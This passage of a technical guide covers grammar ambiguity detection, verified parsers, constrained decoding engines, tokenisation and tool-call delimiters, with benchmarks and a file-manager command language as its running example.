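Each palindrome has one parse tree, but no fixed number of lookahead symbols is enough for a parser reading from the left to determine when it has reached the middle.

When there is a conflict, the designer needs to know whether it comes from a real ambiguity. *Walking on SR-automata to detect grammar ambiguity* (2019) describes a method that takes one conflict at a time, looks for a string that the parser could accept however it resolved the conflict, and then checks that string against the exact rules. *Grammar Repair with Examples and Tree Automata* (2026) presents Greta, a tool that also repairs the grammar. Greta takes the ambiguities that the parser generator Menhir reports, shows the user two trees, and rewrites the grammar to match the one the user chooses. For the file manager,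 the designer would choose between the five-file tree and the seven-file tree. The evaluation tried every possible answer instead of recruiting users, so it does not show how well people choose.

#### Searching up to a length

The simplest search generates every string up to some length and looks for any with more than one parse tree. Basten, who benchmarked several detection tools, notes that the results are always correct but that the search may never end. It also gets much slower as strings get longer.

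*Analyzing Context-Free Grammars Using an Incremental SAT Solver* (Axelsson, Heljanko and Lange, 2008) searches for ambiguity with a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Some variables in the formula represent "symbol i of the string is a", and others represent "nonterminal A can produce symbols i to j". Constraints tie these variables to the grammar's rules, and a final constraint requires that some nonterminal can produce the same stretch of text in two ways. A solution gives both the string and the two parse trees.

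For the file manager's original grammar, five symbols are enough:

```
name except name and name
```

Set can produce this string by dividing it at symbol 2 or at symbol 4.

The formula's size grows with the cube of the length, and a solver can reuse earlier work when the length increases. Axelsson and colleagues ran the tool on 81 ambiguous grammars with 3 to 862 rules, including grammars for C, SQL and Pascal, and confirmed that all were ambiguous. They compared it with published timings for AMBER, a tool that generates trees one at a time. On Pascal, their tool was more than 1,000 times faster and reached a length of 25 symbols in reasonable time, while AMBER took 100,000 seconds to reach 17. The comparison is rough, because their tool looked for ambiguous pieces of programs and AMBER looked for whole ambiguous programs. Since every test grammar was ambiguous, the results do not show how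 long a designer should search before trusting a tool that has found nothing.

A command language can avoid this problem by limiting the length of its commands. If the parser rejects every command longer than 25 terminals, and a search of all strings up to 25 terminals finds no ambiguity, then every command the parser accepts has exactly one parse tree. The checker and the executor must both enforce the limit.

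Formats in which indentation affects meaning, as in Python, need a different tool. In *Automated Ambiguity Detection in Layout-Sensitive Grammars*, Liu, Zhu and He extended the SAT approach to cover them.

#### Approximations that can raise false alarms

ACLA, a method from Brabrand and colleagues, can prove that a grammar is unambiguous for strings of every length. It relies on a theorem that every ambiguity comes from one of two overlaps.

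In a vertical ambiguity, two alternatives for the same nonterminal produce the same string. For example, the file manager's line `all except signed and drafts` fits both `Set except Set` and `Set and Set`. In a horizontal ambiguity, a single alternative can divide a string between its parts in two ways. For example, `all except signed except drafts` fits `Set except Set` with either `except` as the main operator.

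More precisely, write L(α) for the strings that a sequence of symbols α can produce. A grammar is unambiguous exactly when it meets two conditions:

- For any two alternatives α and β of the same nonterminal, L(α) and L(β) have no string in common.
- For any way of cutting an alternative into a left part α and a right part β, there are no strings x, a and y, with a non-empty, such that L(α) contains both x and xa while L(β) contains both y and ay.

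If the second condition fails, the string xay has two trees, because a can belong to either part.

No algorithm can test these conditions for every grammar either. ACLA therefore replaces each L(α) with a larger set that a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, can recognise. Programs can test such sets for overlap. If the larger sets do not overlap, neither do the originals, and the grammar is unambiguous. If they overlap, the overlap may come only from the added strings, in which case the warning is a false alarm.

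For the palindromes, ACLA replaces the strings from `a P a` with all strings of at least two letters that begin and end in a, and treats `b P b` in the same way. These two sets do not overlap. The other comparisons also succeed, so ACLA classifies the grammar as unambiguous, even though no LR(k) parser can handle it for any lookahead k.

The larger sets preserve the order of symbols but not which brackets belong together. This matters for the layered file-manager grammar because it has the same shape as an arithmetic grammar for which ACLA first gave five false warnings. The tool could not distinguish an operator inside brackets from one outside. Brabrand and colleagues eliminated all five warnings by giving the tool a second copy of the rules, with every symbol marked, for text inside brackets.

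With this technique, ACLA confirmed that 22 of the 24 unambiguous grammars in Schmitz's collection were unambiguous. On 70 further grammars with 3 to 16 rules each, it raised false alarms for 4 of the 24 unambiguous ones. It reported only real ambiguities, with example strings, for 27 of the 46 ambiguous ones. The slowest published example, a grammar of RNA structures with 64 rules, took just under a second. Schmitz had written a different approximation tool, and every unambiguous grammar in the benchmarks passed at least one of the two, so running both is worthwhile.

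The method does not analyze the lexer, a task left to future work. A table check doesn't analyze it either, so neither detects the ambiguity that a label named "and" creates. The designer has to rule out such cases separately or write the grammar in single characters for the check.

#### Random strings

*Exploring Ambiguity in Context-Free Grammars through Randomized Search* (Vasudevan and Tratt, 2025) describes SinBAD, a tool that generates random strings from a grammar and feeds them to an Earley parser. The parser keeps every possible parse, so it detects when a string has more than one. Their earlier paper on this kind of search is *Search-Based Ambiguity Detection in Context-Free Grammars* (2012).

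They compared SinBAD with ACLA and with AmbiDexter, which can first discard rules that cannot cause ambiguity and then search the rest exhaustively. The test used 1,000 randomly generated grammars and 20 grammars for Pascal, SQL, Java and C that had been altered to make them ambiguous. The table shows how many grammars each tool found to be ambiguous within a time limit.

| Tool | Random, 10 s | Random, 90 s | Altered, 10 s | Altered, 300 s |
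|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACLA | 81 | 360 | 14 | 15 |
| AmbiDexter, with filtering | 356 | 376 | 16 | 19 |
| SinBAD, spreading its choices over all rules | 357 | 554 | 20 | 20 |
| SinBAD, finishing strings quickly | 499 | 629 | 16 | 16 |

Random search did well, but no single setting was best on both sets of grammars. Nobody knows how many of the 1,000 random grammars are ambiguous, and Vasudevan and Tratt concede that their generator may favour their own tool. Results also vary from run to run. For example, the quick setting found 634 ambiguous grammars in 30 seconds but only 629 in 90 seconds.

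A designer can run the same kind of parser on commands that models have written, which are more relevant than random ones. Although the ambiguity of a grammar is undecidable in general, an algorithm can check a single string for ambiguity in a time that grows with the cube of its length. After launch, a system can therefore use the parser to test each command as it arrives and reject any with more than one parse tree, even if nobody has proved the grammar unambiguous.

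### Verified parsers

That safeguard depends on the parser having no bugs. A verified parser has a mathematical proof about its code, and a separate program, usually a proof assistant, has checked the proof. *A Verified Packrat Parser Interpreter for Parsing Expression Grammars* (2020) points out that the parser was one of the few identifiable weaknesses of CompCert, a verified compiler.

The proof usually establishes that the parser is sound, meaning that any tree it returns is a tree of the input under the grammar, and complete, meaning that it rejects an input only if no tree exists for it. *Intrinsic Verification of Parsers and Formal Grammar Theory in Dependent Lambek Calculus* (2025) builds soundness into the programming language, whose type checker accepts a parser only if every tree it can return matches the input. Completeness requires an extra proof that no string matches both the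 grammar for accepted strings and the grammar for rejected strings.

Soundness and completeness don't rule out ambiguity. With the file manager's original grammar, a parser that always returns the five-file tree can be sound and complete, and so can one that always returns the seven-file tree. A verified checker and a verified executor could therefore treat the drafts differently.

To exclude this, the parser has to distinguish inputs with one tree, several trees and no tree. The proof has to show that when the parser reports a single tree, no other exists, and that when it reports an ambiguity, there are at least two. CoStar, a parser verified with the Coq proof assistant, reports ambiguous inputs in this way for grammars without left recursion.

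Verified parsers for LL(1) grammars and parsing expression grammars do not need the third answer, because neither kind of grammar can give a string two parse trees. For a parsing expression grammar, the proof shows that the parser tries the alternatives in the written order, but not that the designer chose the right order.

A proof of this kind shows only that code follows its specification, which may itself be wrong. EverParse, for example, generates C code from a description of a data format. According to *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026), the proof guarantees that the code follows the description for every sequence of bytes, always terminates and never overflows an integer. If the designer gave `and` and `except` the wrong precedence, the proof would still succeed.

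The evaluator that turns a tree into a set of files needs its own proof, as does any code that decodes or trims the text before parsing. The result also relies on the software that checked the proof and on the C compiler. Most importantly, a proof about the checker's parser does not cover an executor that parses the text again with different code.

### Comparing two grammars

If the checker and the executor have separate context-free grammars, no algorithm can decide in every case whether both grammars accept the same strings. This can be proved by reusing the construction from Post's correspondence problem.

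1. A parser with a stack can recognise the strings that A produces without ever having to guess, so the strings that A does not produce also form a context-free language. The same is true of B.
2. A third grammar can therefore generate every string that at least one of A and B fails to produce.
3. That grammar generates all strings exactly when A and B have none in common, which means that the list of pairs has no match. A program that could compare it with a grammar for all strings would solve the Post correspondence problem.

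The answer is different for deterministic pushdown automata, which are machines that read from left to right with a stack as memory and never have more than one possible move. Sénizergues proved that an algorithm can decide whether two of them accept the same strings, a question that had been open for 30 years according to *Dividing Line between Decidable PDA's and Undecidable Ones* (2014). *Equivalence of pushdown automata via first-order grammars* (Jančar, 2018) gives an alternative proof. Every LL(1) or LR(1) grammar corresponds to such a machine, so an algorithm can in principle decide whether two of these grammars generate the same strings.

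In practice, a bounded search is easier to run. Axelsson and colleagues tested their SAT tool on about 2,000 grammars that students in Helsinki had submitted as homework for 40 languages. They first compared each grammar with the sample solutions on strings of up to 15 symbols, which mostly took less than a tenth of a second, and dropped those that matched none of them. They then checked the remaining 251 on strings of up to 50 symbols, which took 23 seconds on average. A grammar that passed this second check accepts the same strings of up to 50 symbols as the sample solution it was compared with.

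Even a perfect comparison of languages would not distinguish the left-grouping grammar from the right-grouping one, because the two build different trees for the same strings. The same problem occurs in biology. Brabrand and colleagues tested six unambiguous grammars of RNA folding that all generate the same language but use different rules, which lead to different statistical models.

Counting trees does not help either. Two grammars are multiplicity equivalent if they give every string the same number of trees. *On the Computation of Distances for Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars* (2014) reports that algorithms for checking this exist only for particular classes of grammar, and *Weighted One-Deterministic-Counter Automata* (2023) links the general case to a long-standing open problem. Even a working check would not distinguish the left-grouping grammar from the right-grouping one, because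 each gives every command exactly one tree.

What matters for a command is how its parts group, and an algorithm can compare that directly. It works on fully bracketed strings, which show their own grouping:

1. For each bracketed string, record which nonterminals of the first grammar can produce it with that grouping, and which nonterminals of the second can.
2. Work from small strings to large ones. The record for a string depends only on the records for its parts, and there are finitely many possible records, so the program can find every record that ever occurs.
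3. If a record includes the start symbol of one grammar but not of the other, the grammars disagree about that string.

Rules that only rename a nonterminal, such as `Set → Group`, should not count as a level of brackets. For `((all except signed) and drafts)`, the record contains Set in the left-grouping grammar and nothing in the right-grouping one. The algorithm therefore finds the disagreement as soon as it reaches three names. The number of records can grow exponentially with the number of nonterminals, but a command language usually has few nonterminals.

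This comparison requires both grammars to be written down. Many executors define their grammar only in code, and then the only option left is to run both parsers on the same commands and compare the results.

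## What constrained decoding guarantees

In constrained decoding, the serving software enforces a grammar while the model generates its output. At each step, it excludes every token that would make a valid command impossible. If the software is correct and the output ends normally, the grammar will accept the resulting string, but the executor may still parse that string into a different tree than the checker did.

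### The masking algorithm

The program that enforces the grammar is usually called an engine. Before each token, it computes a mask, the set of tokens the model may write next. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (Hua, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact rule. Let x be the text so far, b(v) the bytes of token v, and L(G) the language of the grammar G.

- The mask includes a text token v if there is some continuation y for which x b(v) y is in L(G).
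- The mask includes the stop token, which ends the output, if x itself is in L(G).

Each step then runs as follows:

1. The engine holds every state the parser could be in after reading x.
2. From these states it finds the tokens that leave the text completable.
3. It sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero.
4. The sampler picks one of the remaining tokens, whose probabilities now add up to 1.
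5. The engine feeds the bytes of that token to the parser and updates the states.

Many engines use an Earley parser, which keeps a list of partly matched rules. In each entry, a dot separates the part of the rule already matched from the part still to come, and a number records where the match began. The parser predicts by adding the rules for any nonterminal that comes next, and scans by moving the dot past a terminal when it arrives. When it reaches the end of a rule, it completes the rule by moving the dot forward in the entries that needed it.

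The file manager's original, ambiguous grammar shows how this works. To keep the example short, assume that every word is one token.

| Text so far | Mask |
|---|---|
| `delete` | any name |
| `delete all` | `except`, `and`, stop |
| `delete all except` | any name |
| `delete all except signed` | `except`, `and`, stop |
| `delete all except signed and` | any name |
| `delete all except signed and drafts` | `except`, `and`, stop |

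After `signed`, two entries in the parser's list are waiting for `and`:

```
Set → Set • "and" Set      began at "signed"
Set → Set • "and" Set      began at "all"
```

The Set before the dot is `signed` in the upper entry and `all except signed` in the lower one. Both entries need the same word, so both advance when the model writes `and`. After `drafts`, the parser has two complete matches for everything that follows `delete`:

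```
Set → Set "except" Set •   began at "all"    (five-file tree)
Set → Set "and" Set •      began at "all"    (seven-file tree)
```

A constrained decoder allows the stop token once the text has at least one complete parse. If two parse trees are still valid when the model generates that token, generation ends without ruling out either one, and the application receives only the text.

### Equal languages give equal masks

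Replacing the grammar in the engine with an unambiguous one does not settle the grouping if the new grammar accepts the same strings. This follows from the theorem by Alpay and Senturk that grammars with the same language allow the same next tokens, which has a short proof:

1. A text token v is in the mask after text u exactly when some string in the language begins with u followed by the text of v. The stop token is in the mask exactly when u is in the language.
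2. Both conditions depend only on which strings are in the language and not on the rules that produce them.
3. Two grammars with the same language therefore give the same answer for every u and every v.

The left-grouping and right-grouping grammars accept the same strings as the ambiguous original. With the same model, prompt and random seed, an engine would produce the same command under any of the three. The mask ensures that the command belongs to the language, but it cannot determine the command's parse tree.

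The mask can affect grouping only if the designer changes the strings themselves. Under the grammar with compulsory brackets, the mask after `delete (all except signed` allows only the closing bracket. To group `signed` with `drafts`, the model has to write another opening bracket before `signed`, and any later parser can then recover the grouping from the text.

### How a mask changes what the model writes

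Compulsory brackets create a new hazard when an engine enforces them. Suppose the model is going to write `delete all except (signed and drafts)`, leaving out the outer brackets. The grammar requires a set that does not start with a bracket to be a single name, so after `delete all` the mask allows only the stop token. Even if the model gives `except` a probability of 97 percent and the stop token 3 percent, the sampler has to stop, and the command deletes all ten files. Without the mask, the model would have finished the line and the parser would have rejected it.

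One remedy is to add a separate command for deleting everything, such as `delete-everything`, and forbid `all` as the whole set after `delete`. The mask then excludes `all` immediately after `delete`, so the model has to open a bracket or name a smaller set. The serving software can also record how much probability the mask removes at each step, and reject a command if the mask removed nearly all the probability at any step.

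The problem arises because the mask accounts for whether a token can lead to a valid string, but not for how likely the model is to complete one. Alpay and Senturk illustrate this with a language that contains only the strings `a` and `ba`. Their model starts with `a` 60 percent of the time and with `b` 40 percent of the time. After an initial `a`, it stops 10 percent of the time. After `b`, it writes `a` 1 percent of the time and then always stops. Without the mask, it produces `a` in 6 percent of cases and `ba` in 0.4 percent, so `ba` makes up 6.25 percent of its valid outputs. With the mask, the model still starts with `b` 40 percent of the time, but the mask then forces it to complete `ba`, whose share rises to 40 percent.

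Let h(x) be the probability that the model, sampling without a mask, completes the text x into a valid string. To preserve the model's relative probabilities for valid strings, a sampler must multiply the probability of each token v by h(xv)/h(x). Masking instead scales up the probabilities of all the tokens it allows by the same factor. At a given step, the two methods agree only if h is the same after every allowed token. In practice, h is hard to compute because it depends on every possible continuation.

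Masks can still help a lot when the language is new to the model. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression*, tested three models on Bython, a variant of Python with braces and semicolons, after describing it in the prompt. A mask raised the share of gpt-oss-20b's programs that were syntactically correct from 13 to 72 percent, and the share that passed all their tests from 11 to 47 percent. The same model's JSON was always syntactically correct without a mask. A home-made command language is unfamiliar to models, as Bython is, although stronger models may need less help.

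### What ambiguity costs the engine

Equivalent grammars give the same masks but can require very different amounts of work. Alpay and Senturk measure this work as structural ambiguity cost, the number of new parse alternatives a parser has to store when it reads another symbol.

Their main example is the grammar S → SS | a | b, with its 4,862 trees for ten symbols. No sensible parser stores them one by one. It can use a packed forest, which records each stretch of text once, together with every point at which the rule S → SS can split it. A split is fixed by three positions: the start of the stretch, the split point and the end. A string of n symbols has n + 1 positions, so the number of splits is

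C(n+1, 3) = (n+1)n(n−1)/6.

There are 165 splits for 10 symbols and 166,650 for 100. The t-th symbol adds t(t−1)/2 splits, so the hundredth adds 4,950.

The grammar S → aS | bS | ε produces the same strings as the first grammar, plus the empty string, which an extra start rule can add to the first grammar. It is unambiguous, and a suitable parser needs only constant work per token. The language contains every string over a and b, so the correct mask never excludes anything. An engine that keeps the full forest for the ambiguous grammar does cubic work to compute this trivial mask.

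Alpay and Senturk prove that no engine can avoid this overhead if it must be able to list every parse afterwards. An engine that only computes masks can discard the split points, but an Earley parser can still take cubic time on an ambiguous grammar.

The best way to write the unambiguous grammar depends on the engine. Sullivan and Koller note that Earley parsers run in linear time on LR(k) grammars without right recursion. With the right-recursive form S → aS | bS | ε, a plain Earley parser has to complete every open S again at each letter, because the string could end there. The left-recursive form S → Sa | Sb | ε avoids this, but the transformers-cfg engine cannot parse left-recursive rules. Both forms give the same masks, so a designer can use whichever one the engine handles best, as long as nobody mistakes the trees from the engine's grammar for the trees the executor builds.

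### How current engines compute masks

The simplest engine would run the parser on every token in the vocabulary at every step. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so practical engines are designed to avoid most of these checks.

The original XGrammar used a pushdown automaton. For each state, it computed in advance and cached which tokens were always valid, never valid, or dependent on the rest of the stack. Only the last group needed checking during generation. But if a grammar leaves the parser with several possible moves, the number of pushdown states can grow exponentially. *XGrammar-2* gives this as a reason for switching to an Earley parser, which it uses with a similar cache.

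Formatron, the engine in *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025), also combines an Earley parser with stored masks. It looks up a mask for each terminal that could come next, merges these masks, and checks the remaining tokens against the full parse. LLGuidance, another Earley engine, arranges the vocabulary in a prefix tree. If the grammar rules out a prefix, the engine skips every token that starts with it.

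Parser Stack Classification (PSC) starts from an LR parser, precomputes which stacks would accept each token, and combines the results into one finite automaton. During generation, the automaton reads the stack once and returns the whole mask. PSC handles only deterministic grammars, so the file manager would need something like its layered grammar first.

*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* reports the following average times per mask, in microseconds, for Llama 3's vocabulary.

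| Engine | Parser | Java | SQL | JSON schemas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatron | Earley | 393,540 | 303,974 | stopped responding |
| XGrammar | Earley, in the version tested | 309,514 | 324,664 | 26,258 |
| GreatGramma | pushdown | 21,403 | 20,955 | 8,556 |
| LLGuidance | Earley | 1,352 | 826 | 73 |
| PSC | LR | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.3 |

*XGrammar-2* reports a different ranking for tool calls mixed with ordinary text. LLGuidance took about 250 microseconds per token in one format and more than 1,000 in another, while XGrammar-2 averaged about 13 in the slower format. Each paper's results favour its own engine, and the workloads differ, so neither ranking reliably predicts performance on a different grammar.

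PSC and XGrammar-2 also differ in preparation time. PSC needed about 28 seconds for each JSON schema, and 78 minutes and 255 GiB of memory for SQL. XGrammar-2 needed about 10 milliseconds for a set of tools. It reuses parts of grammars it has already processed. In a simulation in which each request offered 100 tools drawn at random, no complete grammar recurred, but about 80 percent of their parts did. PSC therefore suits a command language that stays fixed, while XGrammar-2 suits an application whose tools change with each request.

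Sullivan and Koller's method, CFGzip, speeds up an existing engine by grouping tokens that the grammar treats alike. It reduced Llama's 128,256 tokens to about 3,100 groups for C++ and about 255 for a typical JSON schema. On Bython, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model took 1.4 seconds per program without a mask, 12.6 seconds with XGrammar-2 alone, and 1.8 seconds with CFGzip added. Hua and colleagues address grammars that grow during generation. The file manager's grammar would grow this way if a model could create a label and then use it. Their engine updates only the affected parser states, which made a typical update about 11 times faster than parsing the text again.

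For a small command language, speed should rarely be the deciding factor. In the *XGrammar-2* tests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced about 96 tokens per second for a single request, or one every 10 milliseconds. A mask that takes 73 microseconds adds less than 1 percent to the time per token.

All engines should produce the same masks for the same language, but they do not. In the PSC tests, Formatron rejected a third of the valid SQL samples because it did not accept column aliases, and LLGuidance reported that the Go grammar was too complex. Sullivan and Koller found that LLGuidance rejected valid C++, and they note that GreatGramma and another engine, SynCode, sometimes let invalid tokens through. Wrong rejections can also be dangerous, because the model then continues with a different command. The application should parse the finished text whether or not an engine constrained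 it, and the designer should test the engine on known valid commands before relying on it.

### Tokens and characters

A grammar describes characters, but the model chooses tokens. The word "drafts" can be one token or "dra" followed by "fts". If the vocabulary also has a token for each of the six letters, the model can spell the word in five ways: as one token, or as two halves, each written as one token or as three single letters. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes that the number of ways to tokenize a text grows exponentially with its length.

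A tokeniser always converts a given string to the same tokens, called its canonical tokenisation, but a model can generate that string from other tokens. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) describes a method that, like Outlines, XGrammar and LLGuidance, accepts any token sequence that spells a valid string. GENRE, an older system, allowed only one fixed tokenisation of each value. The paper compared the two approaches on Qwen3-8B with lists of 500 to 5,000 values, always taking the most likely token, and they produced identical token sequences in every sample. Random sampling could produce non-canonical tokenisations more often.

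An engine can enforce canonical tokenisation if the application needs it. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) proves that, for the most common type of tokeniser, a sequence is canonical exactly when every pair of neighbouring tokens is. The engine therefore only has to check that each candidate token forms a canonical pair with the token before it. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) proves, for three common types of tokeniser, that no later token can make a non-canonical sequence canonical, so the engine has to check from the start.

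Tokenisation can also change when the model reads its own output back. If the model wrote "drafts" as "dra" and "fts", and the application includes the command as text in the next prompt, the tokeniser may turn the word into the single token "drafts". *Broken Tokens?* finds that models cope well with unusual tokenisations, but *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) finds that this varies between languages. The more serious risk is that a checker searching for the token number assigned to "drafts" will miss the word when it is split into two tokens. Checkers should work on the decoded text or, better, on the tree.

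Tokens also cross the boundaries between terminals. Many vocabularies have a token for two closing brackets, `))`. In the bracketed grammar it is valid after

```
delete (all except (signed and drafts
```

because it closes both sets. It is invalid after

```
delete ((all except signed
```

even though two brackets are open here too. The first closing bracket completes the inner set, and the outer one then needs an operator. The engine has to read both characters of the token against the stack to find this out.

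The opposite problem arises when one character spans several tokens. The lexer that PSC borrowed from GreatGramma assumes that each Unicode character lies within a single token, so it rejected some valid samples in which the tokeniser had split a character. If users can name their labels in any script, the designer should test such labels. The next section covers reserved control tokens, which mark the parts of a conversation.

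### What lies outside the guarantee

The guarantee covers only output that ends with the stop token. If the model reaches a length limit first, the engine has ensured only that the text could still become valid. Sullivan and Koller cut off every output at 500 tokens, and even with a mask, only half of gpt-oss-20b's C++ programs compiled. They attribute such failures to the limit, although a compiler also rejects programs for undeclared names and wrong types, which a context-free grammar does not cover.

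A truncated command can also be valid. If the output limit cuts off `delete all except signed and drafts` after the fourth word, the result is `delete all except signed`, which deletes the drafts. Requiring an end mark, such as a semicolon, makes the truncated command a syntax error. The application should also check why generation stopped and discard any command that reached the limit.

The engine may enforce less than the schema requires. In the PSC experiments on 99 JSON tasks, the script could not convert five of the schemas, so for those the engine enforced only the general JSON grammar, which guarantees valid JSON but allows any fields. If a schema limits a refund to 100 dollars and the engine ignores that limit, the mask still allows a refund of 5,000 dollars.

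Buyers of hosted models face the same issue with a provider's "strict" mode, because the name does not reveal how the mode works and they usually cannot inspect the engine. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) distinguishes interfaces that guide the model with a description of the schema from those that mask tokens. Only a mask can rule a token out. A buyer should find out which schema keywords the provider enforces, whether it rejects or silently drops the others, and what it returns when an answer is cut off. Prompting the model to break each limit in turn is a useful test, though passing it does not prove that a mask is in place. The application should still validate the arguments against the full schema before acting on them.

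The mask also does not cover changes that other software makes to the output afterwards. Many applications strip Markdown code markers, trim spaces, repair quotation marks or re-serialize JSON. Each step can produce a string that is outside the language or has a different parse tree. Any check should therefore run on the final text or tree.

A mask can also exclude the action the task requires. Li and colleagues found that several open-weight models stopped calling tools when the application also required the final answer to follow a JSON schema. The serving software had turned the schema into a mask for the whole output, so the models could not write the marker that opens a tool call. Their answers still followed the schema but lacked the information the tools would have supplied. Li and colleagues restored the calls by letting the model use its tools first and applying the schema only to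 the final answer. XGrammar-2 instead lets the model write freely until it produces a tool's opening tag, then applies that tool's grammar.

Finally, a valid call can contain the wrong values. *XGrammar-2* tested four Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on a benchmark of tool calls. With the mask, all their calls followed the schema, but only 33 percent of the smallest model's calls and 86 percent of the largest model's were correct. Without the mask, 6 and 46 percent were correct. These models date from 2024, and newer ones should produce correct values more often, but the mask cannot exclude a wrong value that has the same form as the right one.

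Constrained decoding can turn an invalid command into a harmful one. Suppose a user asks the file manager to delete the invoices, but the folder has no `invoices` label. Without a mask, the model might write `delete invoices`, and the parser would reject it. With a mask that allows only existing labels, the model has to choose one of those, and might write `delete signed` instead. The grammar should therefore always include a harmless alternative, such as an `ask` command followed by a question to the user.

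## Marking where a tool call begins and ends

Before a program can parse a command, it has to find the command in the model's reply. The reply is a single stream of tokens that may contain reasoning, an explanation for the user and several calls. If the checker and the executor use different start or end points for a command, they parse different commands, even if they share an unambiguous grammar for commands.

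### How a server finds a call

Each model comes with a chat template, a small program that turns the conversation and the list of tools into a prompt. The template usually shows the model what a call looks like. When the model replies, the server's tool parser looks for an opening marker, reads up to the closing marker, and moves the tool's name and arguments into a separate list called `tool_calls`. The rest of the reply becomes the ordinary answer.

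An engine that constrains decoding has to look for the same markers while the model is still writing. *XGrammar-2* applies a tool's grammar once the tool's opening tag appears. It uses an Aho–Corasick automaton to search for all the tags at once. If the text starts to match a tag and then departs from it, the automaton falls back to a shorter match that is still possible. When the call ends, the model can write freely again.

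Most current formats belong to one of four families. Here are three of them, with invented tags and a tool called `write_readme` that takes one argument:

```
JSON inside tags:      <call>{"name": "write_readme", "arguments": {"text": "Hello"}}</call>
Tagged parameters:     <call=write_readme><arg=text>Hello</arg></call>
Function-call syntax:  <call>write_readme(text="Hello")</call>
```

In the fourth family, the reply consists of messages on separate channels. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use such a format, called Harmony. Its markers are reserved tokens, which are vocabulary items that never stand for ordinary text. They mark where each message starts, which channel it is on, and where its content begins and ends. Reasoning goes on the analysis channel. A tool call goes on the commentary channel, with the tool's name in the message's header and the arguments in the content.

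| Format | What ends a text value | Example of a model |
|---|---|---|
| JSON inside tags | a quotation mark | Mistral Nemo |
| Tagged parameters | a closing tag | Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2 |
| Function-call syntax | a quotation mark | LFM2 |
| Channels | a quotation mark, inside a message that a reserved token ends | gpt-oss |

Formats also vary within a family. *Auto-Parser Architecture*, part of the documentation for the open-source engine llama.cpp, lists JSON formats that put the tool's name in a field, in the surrounding tag, or as a JSON key. Some models label the arguments "arguments" and others "parameters". Red Hat warns that a parser expecting the wrong label may pass empty values to the tool without raising an error.

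Tagged parameters are convenient for long texts such as source code, because the model does not have to escape quotation marks or line breaks. However, they do not distinguish numbers from strings. In an example from Modular's documentation, `<n>42</n>` could stand for the integer 42 or the string "42", so the parser has to look up the type in the tool's schema. If the checker and the executor have different versions of the schema, they can read different values from the same text.

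### A file that contains the closing tag

Suppose a user asks for a README file that documents the tagged format above. The model writes this call:

```
<call=write_readme><arg=text>End each value with </arg> on the same line.</arg></call>
```

If the text is `End each value with </arg> on the same line.`, a parser that stops at the first closing tag reads only `End each value with `, while one that stops at the last closing tag reads the whole sentence. Stopping at the first tag leaves ` on the same line.</arg>` unread. A strict parser would then reject the call, because only another argument or the end of the call may follow a value. A lenient parser would skip the leftover text, and the call would write half the sentence to the file and report success.

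The last closing tag is the right choice here, but it fails when a reply contains two calls:

```
<call=write_readme><arg=text>See the licence.</arg></call>
<call=write_licence><arg=text>Free to copy.</arg></call>
```

A parser that stops at the first closing tag finds both calls. One that stops at the last finds a single call to `write_readme`, whose text runs from "See the licence." to "Free to copy.", including the tags in between. If the checker used the second rule and an executor used the first, the checker would approve one call and the executor would run two.

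Neither rule can be right every time, because a model that wanted those tags in its README would have written exactly the same characters. The format is ambiguous in the sense used throughout, since its grammar lets a value be any text. llama.cpp's *Parsing Model Output* warns of the same problem with this rule, in which `.*` matches any text:

```
root ::= "<arg>" .* "</arg>"
```

JSON inside tags is safer, because JSON marks its own end. In

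```
<call>{"name": "write_readme", "arguments": {"text": "End each call with </call>."}}</call>
```

a parser that cuts at the first `</call>` gets JSON that stops in the middle of a string. An ordinary JSON parser will reject it, though software that repairs truncated JSON may turn it into a shortened file. A better tool parser reads one complete JSON value first and only then expects the closing tag, so a tag inside a string has no effect.

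*Stateful Inference for Low-Latency Multi-Agent Tool Calling* (2026) detects the end of a call in a similar way during generation. After the opening marker, a small program adds one for each opening brace and subtracts one for each closing brace, then stops generation when the count returns to zero. This saved 20 to 40 percent of the tokens per turn in tasks with chains of calls by cutting off prose after the call. The paper does not claim that it made the calls more accurate. A counter like this must ignore braces inside strings, because a stray `}` in a README would otherwise end the call early.

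### Remedies for the closing tag

Escaping gives the closing tag a different spelling inside values. For example, the format could require `&lt;` for every `<` in a value and `&amp;` for every `&`. The parser finds the boundaries first and then restores the original characters. The model can write any text, but it must apply the escaping, and every program that reads the value must undo it exactly once. If the checker undoes it twice and the executor once, they can end up with different texts.

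A length prefix gives the value's length, as in `<arg=text 44>` for the README sentence. The parser takes exactly 44 characters and then checks that a closing tag follows. This method also allows any text in the value, and it works well when ordinary software writes the message. But a model has to give the length before writing the text, and models count characters unreliably. Enforcing the count with a mask would make this worse, because a model that had written 40 as the length would have to cut the sentence short. The format must also specify whether the length is in characters or bytes, since "é" is one character but usually two bytes.

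A third remedy is to end the value with a reserved token. The real end marker is then a single token, while the same characters in a README are several ordinary tokens. A parser that works on tokens can tell them apart, but one that receives only text may be unable to, because the two may look identical once the server has converted them to text. The tokeniser must also encode look-alike text in users' messages and documents as ordinary tokens, or that text could enter the prompt as a real marker.

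The decoding engine also has to distinguish between end markers that are strings and end markers that are tokens. XGrammar's *Structural Tag Usage* describes free-text formats that stop at a string and others that stop at a token. When the marker is a string, a value cannot contain it, whichever tokens the model uses to write it. A value can contain the same characters as a token marker if the model writes them with ordinary tokens.

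Models can have difficulty learning to use reserved tokens. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two coding models with reserved tokens for turns, reasoning and tool calls. Each token has an embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. These embeddings started out random and stayed unchanged until a later training stage. The smaller model still trained stably, but the larger one, with 226 billion parameters, became unstable. Poolside then set each reserved token's embedding to the average of the embeddings of the token's parts, and trained only the input embeddings and the output layer for 100 steps before continuing the main training. Of the strategies Poolside tried, this produced the fewest formatting errors in tool calls from the start of training.

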